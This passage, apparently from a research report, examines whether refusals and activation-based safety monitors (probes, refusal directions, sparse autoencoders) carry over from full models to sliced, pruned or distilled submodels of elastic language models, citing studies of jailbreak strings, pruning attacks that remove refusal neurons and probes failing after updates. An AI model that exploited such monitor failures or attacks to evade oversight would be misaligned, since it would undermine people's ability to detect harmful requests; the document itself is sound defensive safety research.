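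The two cuts are about the same size. In a model like Llama-3-8B, 20 attention heads together hold roughly 0.3% of the weights, as do 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons. The difference is therefore more likely to arise because refusals depend more on feed-forward blocks than on attention, as Zong and colleagues' transplants also suggested.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found redundancy in a model that takes images as well as text. After removing half of the model's weights, the researchers removed 30 components that had seemed critical for safety. The model gave a coherent refusal to 32.5% of harmful inputs, compared with 32.6% when they removed random components instead. However, the model refused only about a third of harmful inputs in either case, which left little room for a further drop.

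Removing weights can also make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) searched for weights that contribute to unsafe answers and removed about 3% of the model's parameters in several rounds. Unsafe-response rates fell to 4.33% in Mistral-Nemo and 3.83% in Mistral-Small, with moderate rates of false refusal. Removing 3% in a single uniform pass severely degraded the model, which scored 2.70 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 7.95 for a model trained with direct preference optimization. A slice could therefore be safer or less safe than its full model, depending on which neurons come last in the order and are removed.

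### Narrow blocks in the middle of the network

Which layers a developer narrows may also matter. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into groups of four layers and copied them one group at a time from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training, each time choosing the group that restored the most refusals. They ran this search on two pairs of models with three sets of harmful prompts, and layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) were chosen first in all six searches. These layers are about a third of the way up the models, which had 28 and 32 layers.

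That could be a problem for Mix'n'Match, because MatFormer recommends putting the wider blocks later. In a 32-layer model with a narrow first half and a wide second half, layers 8 to 11 would all be narrow.

How much this matters probably varies between models. Zong and colleagues copied entire halves of the network, including the attention weights. In one pair, the results matched what the searches would suggest. The first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, and the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. In the other pair, the second half did as well or better, restoring 9, 11 and 18 refusals, compared with 8, 11 and 10 for the first half.

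Adding safety-trained weights didn't always increase refusals either. In five of the six searches, copying in another group of layers reduced the number of refusals at least once. If weights interact like this in an elastic network, safety need not fall steadily as the slices get narrower, and a developer who tests only the widest and narrowest models can't assume that the models in between will score between those two.

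### Pruning for size

In the vision-language study, the researchers pruned the model with Wanda, which sets individual weights to zero but leaves the model's shape unchanged. They sorted the answers into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text. Safety changed sharply as the share of zeroed weights rose from 30% to 50%. At 50%, the model gave fewer harmful answers, but mainly because more of its output was incoherent. Storing each weight in 4 bits (quantization) did much less damage. The quantized model gave coherent refusals to 33.9% of harmful inputs and incoherent text for only 1.9%.

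The closest match to a MatFormer slice is in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), which removed whole feed-forward neurons from Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the larger model, the study narrowed each block's hidden layer in steps from 2.67 to 1.07 times the width of the residual stream. Scores on mathematics and other tests that depend on stored knowledge fell almost continuously. But the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about things like length and format, rose to 174.4% of its original value after 40% of the hidden neurons were removed.

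So a learned behaviour can survive pruning that destroys knowledge. These benchmarks don't test refusal, so they don't show whether refusals would survive as well, and a model that follows instructions more readily might also follow harmful ones. The original models were also probably not trained assistants. A score can't exceed 100%, so the unpruned model can't have scored above 57% on IFEval, which is low for a model trained to follow instructions.

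### From pruned models to elastic slices

Elastic slicing probably does less general damage than the pruning results suggest, because elastic slices, unlike pruned models, were run during training. A half-width slice of Gemma 3n is therefore unlikely to produce the incoherent text that made the pruned models hard to judge, so its refusals should be easier to measure.

Refusals depend on a small share of the neurons, and this dependence is more likely to carry over because it arises in alignment training rather than in pruning. It is a particular concern if the developer aligns only the full model.

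Star Elastic removes residual stream channels, which none of the pruning studies did. The effects of removing neurons from otherwise intact layers may not reliably predict the effects of removing these channels.

### Training after the cut

NVIDIA's elastic models also go through distillation after alignment. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that step. The Huawei researchers tested 32 open models from 13 families on five sets of harmful prompts. Another model judged each answer nine times, and the majority verdict was used. DeepSeek had made several of the tested models by training existing models on the reasoning of its larger R1 model.

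The worst case was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Li and colleagues ended each AdvBench request with a passage that imitated the start of a model's reasoning and assumed the model would help. The original Llama gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of these prompts, and the distilled version to 58.6%. Distillation didn't change the model's size or architecture, so the further training must account for the difference. But distillation made Qwen3-8B more resistant to this attack.

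DeepSeek trained Llama to write like a different model, using examples chosen to teach reasoning, whereas NVIDIA's submodels learn from their own aligned parent. Star Elastic should therefore lose less safety than the distilled Llama did. But both procedures aim at general ability, and Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to make safety an explicit goal at this stage, because it can decline while other skills improve.

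### Is it the slicing or the size?

Suppose someone does test Gemma 3n and finds that E2B gives more harmful answers than E4B. Slicing might be to blame, but perhaps any model of E2B's size would do worse. To separate the two, a tester needs a control: a model of the same size, trained separately on the same data and aligned in the same way. The gap then splits into two parts:

slice − full model = (control − full model) + (slice − control)

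The first bracket is the effect of size, and the second is the effect of slicing. If the unsafe-response rate is 5% for the full model, 12% for the slice and 11% for the control, then size accounts for 6 points of the 7-point increase from the full model to the slice, and slicing accounts for 1. Without the control, the whole increase would seem to come from slicing.

Comparisons of ordinary models suggest that the effect of size is often small. *SafetyFlow* (2025) tested several families on one benchmark of harmful prompts:

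| Family | Harmful answers at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B: 12.1%, 14B: 10.4%, 32B: 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B: 17.2%, 27B: 18.8% |
| GLM-4 | 9B: 30.5%, 32B: 30.4% |

The rate of harmful answers differs by less than two percentage points between sizes within a family, but by up to 20 between families, so the way a developer trains a model seems to matter much more than its size. Phi-4-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave harmful answers to only 5.2% of the prompts. If the same holds for elastic families, a gap of ten points between E4B and E2B would be hard to attribute to size. But the table stops at 8 billion parameters, well above the size of either Gemma 3n model.

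The pattern is less regular under attack. Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety, as larger Gemma models resisted attacks better but larger Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models resisted them worse. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, by Yi, Cong and colleagues, found that most of the 13 small models it tested were quite susceptible to jailbreaks, but a survey of small models can't show whether their size or their training made them susceptible.

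False refusals seem to be more common in smaller models. In *aiXamine* (2025), Qwen2.5-14B was better than Qwen2.5-7B at answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and Llama-3.2-3B was better than Llama-3.2-1B. A narrow slice that refuses too many harmless requests may therefore be doing so because it is small, as other small models do.

A small model can also look safe because it is too weak to write a harmful answer, as may have happened with the early exits in the previous section. *LJ-Bench* (2026) tested this on Gemma-2B, which is close to E2B in size. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, so its low harm scores came mostly from refusing. When an attack succeeded, the model's answers could be as specific as those of larger models, so a developer can't assume that a 2-billion-parameter slice is harmless because it is small.

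Judges need to score refusal and harm separately, because if two slices differ in ability, a gap between them could appear in one measure but not the other. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find attacks on four Gemma models. Gemma 1 failed to refuse 59.4% of them, but only 21.3% produced an answer that the judge considered harmful.

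Mitra's results also show why the control must come from the same generation. The attack success rates were 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Mitra tested one size per generation, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and treats the pattern as suggestive because each model had only three runs. Still, anyone comparing Gemma 3n's E2B with a similar-sized model from another generation could easily mistake a change in Google's training for an effect of slicing.

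That rules out the most convenient candidate, Gemma 4's E2B, which is probably a separately trained model of about the right size but belongs to a later generation. The 9-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned from Nemotron Nano V2 is a better control, because it has the same parent and size as the 9-billion-parameter slice of Nemotron Elastic. It is still imperfect, because NVIDIA gave it another round of alignment training after pruning. If the slice gave more harmful answers, either the nesting or the missing round of alignment could be responsible. If the two models did equally well, that would be fairly good evidence that neither had made much difference.

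## Do interpretability findings on the full model hold in its submodels?

Some safety measures depend on a model's internal activations as well as its answers. Suppose researchers find an activation pattern that appears in the full model when a request is harmful, and the developer builds a monitor to detect it. If a phone maker ships a half-size submodel with the same monitor, the monitor may miss harmful requests, even though all the submodel's weights come from the full model.

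Whether a finding on the full model holds in a submodel depends on the kind of finding and on which parts the extraction removes. Some of this can be worked out by arithmetic, but the experimental evidence is indirect because it comes from layer-skipping, pruned, quantized and fine-tuned models rather than nested submodels.

### Probes, directions, features and circuits

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

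score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probe flags the prompt if the score is above zero. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A direction is a vector that researchers can add to the activations, or remove from them, to change what the model does. The best known is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same method. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the averages:

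refusal direction = average harmful activation − average harmless activation

They repeated this at every layer and several token positions, and kept the direction that did best in two tests. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. These tests show that the model uses the information, which a probe can't show because it only detects that the information is present.

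The subtraction always produces a single vector. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, prove that if safety depends on several directions, the subtraction finds only one combination of them, however much data it uses. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept.

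A circuit is a set of neurons or attention heads that together produce a behaviour. For example, Yu and colleagues found refusal circuits in pretrained models.

A submodel can preserve one kind of interpretability finding and lose another. A probe requires only the right vector at one layer, while intervening on a direction also requires the later layers to respond as they did in the full model. A circuit requires many parts to be present together.

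### What each cut changes

An early exit from a frozen model leaves the activations below the exit unchanged, so on the same text a probe at layer 12 gives the same scores whether the model stops at layer 15 or runs all 32 layers. If the model stops at layer 15, layers 16 to 32 don't run, so a probe at layer 20 can't be used and findings about how those layers produce a refusal no longer apply. A Balcony exit replaces those layers with a newly trained block, which research on the full model doesn't cover.

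The scores match only while the text does. Once the two models write different answers, a probe that reads the answer receives different activations.

Layer skipping has a similar effect. The activations are identical up to the first skipped layer and can differ from there on.

A MatFormer slice keeps every residual stream channel, so probes, directions and autoencoders trained on that stream in the full model still have the right dimensions for the slice. But the slice's activations differ from the full model's, so a probe may give wrong readings.

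Circuits are easier to check in this case because the developer can compare a circuit's list of neurons with the cutoff. If a circuit has 20 neurons at random places in the order, a half-width slice has about a one-in-a-million chance of keeping them all. If the submodel still refused, it would probably do so through another circuit.

### How much of a direction is left?

Nemotron Elastic also drops the lowest-ranked channels from the residual stream, so a direction found in the full model has entries for channels that the submodel lacks.

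If d is the direction, and P keeps the surviving channels and sets the rest to zero, then:

retained share = ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared entries of d. For d = (0.6, 0.8), that sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so keeping only the first channel retains 36% of it.

If a direction is spread evenly over all the channels, its retained share equals the share of channels kept, which is 71% for the 12-billion-parameter Star Elastic submodel. The retained share of a real direction could be much higher or lower, because NVIDIA ranks channels by the size of their activations, while the refusal direction depends on how much each channel's activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts.

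If the elastic model stores its channels in ranked order, the developer also has to reorder the entries of d the same way first.

The retained share doesn't determine whether a probe still works. Suppose a probe has weights d. Activations are centred on zero for harmless prompts and on 5d for harmful ones, and each channel varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The probe flags any prompt that scores above 2.5. In the full model, it catches 99.4% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless ones.

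After the cut, the average score of a harmful prompt falls from 5 to 1.8, and the probe catches only 12% of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises this to 93%, with 7% false alarms. The AUROC is still 0.98, so most of the loss came from the old threshold being too high for the new scores.

If harmful prompts had been centred on 2d instead, the same cut would have reduced the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80, and changing the threshold could not restore it. The retained share is 36% in both cases.

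This example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the surviving channel holds the same values as before. Taghibakhshi and colleagues write that all extracted models share the same learned representations. But in Zaccone and colleagues' image classifiers, sharing weights didn't keep the activations the same.

Interventions that add the direction can also fail in a submodel. In the example, the truncated direction has 60% of its original length, and scaling it back up doesn't restore the missing part. Even when the submodel keeps the whole direction, as in a MatFormer slice, adding it causes a refusal only if the remaining neurons in later layers respond to it.

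If refusal depends on several directions, the fraction a submodel keeps needs to be calculated separately for each. An average of 50% could describe a submodel that keeps half of each of two directions, or one that keeps 95% of the first and 5% of the second.

### Recognizing harm is not the same as refusing

A submodel can be unsafe even if a probe transfers to it perfectly. Li and Harris trained a separate probe for harmful intent at each layer, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. On held-out prompts, the probe at layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer-20 probe flagged the prompt and the model still gave a harmful answer.

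If the model was FlexiDepth, as in the other routing experiments, it is unsurprising that the probe at layer 16 still worked, because FlexiDepth leaves the first 16 layers unchanged. But there is no matching count for full-depth Llama, so it isn't clear how many of the 62 failures came from skipping layers.

In the single-layer test described earlier, skipping one more layer reversed six refusals and left 170 unchanged. Running a previously skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Li and Harris counted a result only if two automatic judges agreed on it. Each case is a prompt paired with a layer, so the same prompt may appear several times.

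Only one harmful answer became a refusal. The prompt asked for a 500-word exposé based on unverified claims. The layer-16 probe gave it a score of +8.43, far above zero, but the model refused only when layer 20 ran. A single later layer can therefore determine whether the model refuses, even when the harm is clearly detectable at an earlier layer. This was uncommon, as skipping one layer reversed about 3% of the refusals.

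While the model was reading a request for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities, they also replaced its layer-16 activation at the last token with one from a request to exploit such vulnerabilities. The model first declined to provide tutorials, then explained how to repair the vulnerabilities. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. This suggests that the activation influences refusal without carrying the whole request, but it is a single example.

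Studies of full-size models also separate recognition from refusal. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the activations of base and aligned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious prompts from normal ones with over 95% accuracy, and alignment made little difference. When the researchers converted activations from the middle layers into words, however, malicious prompts produced negative or apologetic words in aligned models but not in base models. They conclude that models learn during pretraining to recognize harm, and that alignment connects this recognition to refusal.

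The 95% may overstate how well the classifiers detect malicious prompts. The malicious prompts came from safety benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers could have picked up differences in style. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a study in which classifiers that only counted words detected malicious prompts as well as probes did, and both failed on new kinds of prompt.

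In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) used a more realistic test based on messages people had sent to a public chatbot. They trained classifiers on harmless messages and on harmful ones that the model refused, then tested them on harmful messages that the model had failed to refuse. The classifiers were over 80% accurate up to layer 12 for both Llama-2 and Vicuna, but much less accurate at later layers.

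These results suggest that a submodel of an elastic network could recognize harmful requests about as well as the full model but refuse them less often. If every size was included in pretraining, each probably learned to recognize such requests. But models learn to connect that recognition to refusal during alignment training, which the developer may have run only at full width.

They also give some reason to think monitoring could work in submodels. A classifier that reads only the first 12 layers would work unchanged in any submodel that keeps those layers intact, and software around the model could block a request the classifier flags, even if the model would answer it.

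### The refusal direction after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili searched for the refusal direction again in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To prune a model, they set half its weights to zero, which leaves the residual stream at full width. The closest elastic equivalent is therefore a MatFormer slice, although a slice removes whole neurons and was included in training.

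In every compressed model tested, a single direction still controlled refusal. Removing it sharply increased harmful answers, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. However, this direction often differed from the one in the original model. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It also shows how many of 100 harmful requests each compressed model failed to refuse, with the original model's figure in brackets.

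| Pruned model | Cosine | Same layer and token position? | Plain requests | With attack string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary data | 0.54 | No | 17 (16) | 24 (9) |
| Llama-2, Wanda, safety data | 0.35 | No | 17 (16) | 13 (9) |
| Llama-2, smallest weights removed | 0.34 | No | 60 (16) | 35 (9) |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary data | 0.90 | Yes | 4 (1) | 13 (1) |
| Llama-3, Wanda, safety data | 0.73 | No | 1 (1) | 4 (1) |

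Wanda removes weights based partly on how active their inputs are on sample text. The sample was either ordinary instructions or harmful requests paired with refusals.

In the quantized models, the cosine was at least 0.99 and the best direction stayed at the same layer and position. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models are less safe because their refusal direction has changed.

Their figures support this only weakly. Two of the Llama-2 models have almost the same cosine, 0.35 and 0.34, but one failed to refuse 17 plain requests and the other 60. The safer of the two Llama-3 models has the lower cosine. Part of the drop in cosine may come from comparing directions at different places in the network. The only pruned model whose best direction stayed at the same place in the network had a cosine of 0.90.

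The results are also less certain because the judge counted any answer, even nonsense, as a failure if it lacked a stock refusal phrase. The model with its smallest weights removed had also lost some general ability.

A better test of transfer is whether the original direction still has an effect in the pruned model. Chhabra and Khalili edited the weights of one layer to strengthen the model's output along that direction. In the Llama-2 model with 60 failures on plain requests, this cut failures by a fifth, to about 48. The original direction still had some influence, even though its cosine with the pruned model's own direction was 0.34. The improvements they report for Llama-3 are hard to interpret because they include an 18.4% drop in failures on plain requests for a model that had failed on only 1 request in 100.

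So a developer can't judge a submodel's safety by how similar its refusal direction is to the full model's. The angle between the two may help the developer decide whether to search for the direction again.

### Old probes on updated models

Making a finished model elastic involves further training, which can change its activations before anyone extracts a submodel. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Some updates quantized the model and others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but none removed any part of the model.

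| Update | Share of tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% |
| LoRA | 43% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 54% |

The 2,520 tests reuse two models and a few updates across different layers and random seeds, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent tests. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is still very large and appeared in both models.

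Some probes were much more fragile than others. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests of the probe that detects personal information, 36% of tests of the one that detects harmful requests, and 8% of tests of the one that distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. AUROC also understated the practical damage. For harmful requests, it fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

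New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The information was usually still there, but the old probe no longer lined up with it. In a smaller set of tests, Duan realigned the activations without labelled examples, which repaired all 111 of the outdated probes that needed repair.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning does more damage than quantization. But it reports clear deterioration after refusal training on XSTest, the benchmark used for Duan's most stable probe, so a probe that still works after one round of safety training may not work after another.

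The same study tested probes that use relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs. The best version lost at most 0.4 points on average after quantization. This approach could suit submodels with fewer channels, because the number of reference inputs stays the same when the residual stream gets narrower. However, it isn't reliably better than standard probes, since another version improved on them in a 3-billion-parameter model but deteriorated more than they did in a 7-billion-parameter model.

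Distillation is closer to what NVIDIA does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes it as a heavier intervention than the fine-tuning in earlier studies, but reports that linear probes can still transfer after the representation has rotated. This is possible because, by the earlier arithmetic, rotating the useful direction to a cosine of 0.6 has the same effect as keeping 36% of it. The old probe still separates the two groups of prompts well if they started far enough apart.

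In an NVIDIA-style submodel, distillation and slicing both change the activations, so a frozen probe could easily become unreliable. Duan's results suggest that retraining the probe would often work, but those results come from models that kept all their layers and channels.

### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

Reusing the full model's sparse autoencoder for every submodel would save the large amount of computation needed to train new ones. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B after pruning half the weights with Wanda. At layer 12 of Gemma, the original autoencoder explained 87% of the variation in the residual stream, compared with 88% for one trained on the pruned model. The gap was larger for the output of the feed-forward block, at 63% compared with 75%.

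*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct the activations of a pruned model that barely predicts text. After Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the official autoencoder left 2.4% of the variation in activations unexplained, up from 1.1%, while the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a pruned model still works, let alone that it refuses harmful requests.

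Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the full models. In Gemma 3 1B at 50% pruning, they found matches for 65% of the rarest fifth of features but only 0.6% of the most common fifth. This seems encouraging for safety, since features for harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary text.

But rare features may match simply because their autoencoders started from the same point. The autoencoders for the original and pruned models seem to have shared a random starting point, and rare features receive few updates during training, so they may have stayed close to where they began. When the team trained two autoencoders on the same model from different starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Comparing autoencoders with different starting points would help to test this explanation.

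Well-matched features were also no more important to the model than poorly matched ones. Deleting one of the 100 best-matched features changed the model's predictions about as much as deleting one of the 100 worst-matched, with a difference of at most 1.2%. But the prompts were ordinary educational web text, so a feature that matters only for harmful requests would have shown little effect.

### What to check in a submodel

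Before relying on a finding from the full model, a developer should check that the submodel contains the parts involved. This means matching the submodel's layers and channels to the full model's, calculating how much of any direction is retained, and comparing a circuit's neurons with the list of kept neurons. These checks require no prompts, and they immediately rule out a probe at a layer that the submodel lacks.

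The next step is to run the old probe on the submodel's own activations and train a new one for comparison. Both need held-out prompts, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. Together, the results help to locate the problem:

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The finding transfers, at least for detection |
| Fails | Works | The information is present but has moved |
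| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it |

A probe trained on the full model can also fail on a submodel just because its threshold is wrong, so the developer should reset the threshold and report both the AUROC and how many harmful prompts the probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. A classifier that only counts words is a useful control, because if it does as well as the probe, the probe may be responding to vocabulary rather than to anything specific to the model.

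For a direction or a feature, the developer should repeat the intervention in the submodel. Adding the refusal direction should produce refusals of harmless requests, and removing it should reduce refusals of harmful ones. A random vector of the same length should do neither. If the original direction fails but a new one works, the submodel may use a similar mechanism in a different position. For a circuit, the developer should switch off the surviving neurons and check whether refusals drop more than when the same number of random neurons are switched off.

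The developer also needs to compare the probe's result with the submodel's answer on each prompt. This comparison finds harmful prompts that the probe flags but the submodel still answers, like the 62 in Li and Harris's experiment. The probe's accuracy alone would not reveal these failures. The checks have to use the exact weights that the developer will release, because further distillation can make a probe outdated again. If users can switch sizes partway through a response, the developer also needs to test the probe after the switch, when the new size is continuing text that another size wrote.

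## Can a submodel be trained to keep the full model's safety behaviour?

A submodel can probably be trained to keep at least some of the full model's safety behaviour. The obvious method is to train every size to refuse harmful requests, and experiments on related models suggest that a modest amount of training can restore many lost refusals. But no paper on an elastic language model has yet reported training every size this way, so the evidence comes from pruned models, layer-skipping models and an image model.

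### A safety loss at every size

A developer who wants every size to refuse can add a safety term to the elastic training loss:

total loss = sum over sizes m of w_m × (task loss of m + λ × safety loss of m)

Elastic training already minimizes the task loss, such as the error in predicting the next token. The safety loss is low when the model at size m refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that resemble them. The weight w_m sets how much size m counts, and λ sets how much safety counts relative to everything else.

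Keeping the two losses separate prevents averaging from diluting the effect of a weakened refusal. In the earlier distillation example, a badly weakened refusal added only 0.0000005 to the average loss. In a safety loss averaged over 50-token refusals, the same failure adds about 0.01 before weighting.

The compute needed to train the submodels depends on how the sizes are nested. In a Matryoshka suite, one pass through the network produces outputs from every size, so the extra loss adds almost no compute. With width slicing, each size needs its own pass, or training has to alternate between sizes. Reinforcement learning takes more compute in either case, because each size must generate its own answers.

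A submodel can get a lot of safety training even if it takes turns with the other model sizes. Star Elastic's second training phase used about 60 billion tokens, 20% of them for the 12-billion-parameter submodel. If 1% of that share had been safety examples, the submodel would have trained on about 120 million tokens of them.

A harder problem is that the sizes share weights, so training one can make another worse. In the toy example with four neurons, training the half-width slice to refuse also raised the full model's refusal margin by 0.6. Suppose the same neurons respond to a harmless question about killing a computer process, and the full model's margin on that question is −0.3. The update would raise the margin to +0.3, and the full model would start refusing the question. The developer therefore needs harmless prompts at every size, including sizes that already refuse harmful requests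 well.

Changing the weights w_m can help, but the gains may shift between model sizes. Godey and Artzi found that rebalancing the weights in a 200-million-parameter suite closed much of the remaining gap in text prediction between its models and separately trained ones, and changed which size was the bottleneck. They did not measure refusals.

Very small submodels may also lack the capacity to learn the behaviour. *aiXamine* compared models of different sizes within several families and concluded that models need a minimum scale to learn complex safety behaviours.

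Even perfect safety results at the trained sizes wouldn't directly show that the other sizes are safe. Taghibakhshi and colleagues avoid this problem in *Star Elastic* by letting users extract only sizes that were included in training. Gemma 3n and MatFormer allow many more sizes. A developer could pick a random size at each step of safety training, much as *Telescopic Language Models* trained random depths until all 20 could predict text, but nobody seems to have tried this with refusals.

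NVIDIA's published losses contain no safety term. Star Elastic's loss has two parts, one for matching the parent model's output and one for meeting the size target. The Nemotron Elastic paper (Taghibakhshi et al.) lists several alternative losses, all forms of next-token prediction or distillation. Google hasn't said which sizes of Gemma 3n went through alignment training, so E2B may have been trained with its own safety loss.

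### The closest experiments

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, did something similar to training refusals at each exit, but with exits in a model's image encoder. The model, LLaVA-1.5, passes the output of a 24-layer image encoder to a language model. When they took the output from an earlier encoder layer than usual, the model answered more harmful text requests, even if the picture was innocent. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on output from the earlier layers, rewarding safe answers.

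The training reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the exits, from 50.6% to 10.5% on one set of held-out requests and from 62.7% to 42.4% on another. Accuracy on questions about images barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.2%. The training helped least at the earliest exits, where the attack success rate on the second set fell only from 83.3% to 67.9%.

Some of the improvement may come from the model being confused rather than refusing, since one of the "safe" answers Bachu and colleagues print says only that the model isn't sure what the user is asking. Their method also seems to train for one chosen layer at a time, and they leave a unified method to future work, so their results don't show whether one set of weights can be safe at every exit.

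*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against tampering that is closer to width slicing. It is meant to keep models refusing after an attacker removes the neurons that refusals depend on most. The method switches those neurons off during training and teaches the rest of the network to refuse without them. Each step also trains the model, with all its neurons on, to match the original model's answer to a harmless request.

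A network with some of its neurons switched off is a nested submodel, so this training in effect applies a safety loss to one submodel and a distillation loss to the full model. It needed only about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Across ten models, pruning attacks succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 prompts before training and on 1 to 44 afterwards, even though the attack searched for the important neurons again after training. Scores on four capability benchmarks mostly held up, with the largest losses in Gemma.

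*Addition by Subtraction* has a similar aim. It freezes the original safety neurons and gradually removes them during fine-tuning, so that new ones form elsewhere.

Making refusals depend on more of the network might also protect submodel sizes that were not used in training. But these methods removed a small set of chosen neurons. Neither study tested a half-width slice, which removes half the neurons in each feed-forward block.

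### Copying the full model's answers

A developer can give harmful and borderline prompts to the aligned full model and train each submodel to match its answers. The developer doesn't have to write refusals or make new judgements about what to refuse, and the training aims directly to make the submodel decide as the full model does. But the submodel also learns the full model's mistakes.

The teacher should be a frozen copy of the full model. Nemotron Elastic's framework also allows the full model to keep training while it serves as the teacher, but its refusal behaviour could then change, and the submodels would be trained to match the changed behaviour.

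Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested this approach on pruned models. They removed 12.5–25% of the layers from four assistants with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the share of unsafe prompts the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. They then retrained the pruned models on the original models' answers, a simpler method than matching probabilities. The training prompts covered six areas, one of which mixed harmful requests with harmless ones.

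One million tokens, split equally between the areas, restored most of the refusals. The published scores imply that the four models then refused about 75% to nearly 100% of the unsafe prompts. So models of this size seem to have enough capacity to refuse plain harmful requests.

The Qwen model shows how much the choice of data matters. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores:

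| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Pruned, one-sixth safety data | about 99% | 59% |
| Pruned, a smaller share of safety data | about 68% | 9% |
| Pruned, no safety data | 50% | 6% |

All three versions were retrained on a million tokens. Without safety data, the model learned to follow instructions again but still answered half of the unsafe prompts, which supports the earlier concern about distillation mixtures that contain few harmful requests. With plenty of safety data, the model learned to refuse harmless questions, as the original did. Averaging the two kinds of success hides this difference, because the average was almost the same with the most safety data as with none.

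The test used 100 prompts of each kind, none of them jailbreaks, and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. The retraining also changed each model's weights separately, but in an elastic network the same updates would affect the other sizes.

### How SafeDepth learns which layers to run

For SafeDepth, Li and Harris froze all of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights and trained only the router and the skip adapters, with safety as one of the goals.

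Li and Harris first trained each adapter to match the real output of its layer in distance and direction. As in FlexiDepth, a skipped layer still stores the token's keys and values.

They then trained the router for efficiency, using ordinary instructions and this loss:

loss = next-token loss + a × KL divergence from the full-depth model + b × share of layers run

The constants a and b set the balance between the terms. The router's inputs are the token's vector, the layer number and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the answer. At this stage, the loss does not depend on whether a whole answer is safe.

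The last phase adds that information. When the model gives an unsafe answer, the training procedure searches for the decisions responsible:

1. It reverses the decision at one layer for every token in the prompt, then generates the whole answer again.
2. If the new answer is safe, it restores the original path and reverses the decision at that layer for one token at a time.
3. If no single change is enough, it tries small combinations.

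The procedure can run a layer that was skipped or skip one that ran. It keeps a change only if the new answer is safe, complete and coherent. It also uses harmless requests to check for new false refusals.

The router then learns to prefer the changes that worked:

loss = −ln(sum of e^S over successful changes / sum of e^S over all tested changes)

S is the router's score for making a change. If the procedure tests four changes with equal scores and one succeeds, the loss is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. Raising the successful change's score by 2 reduces the loss to 0.34. After each update, the procedure generates new answers and searches again, because a change at one layer affects later decisions.

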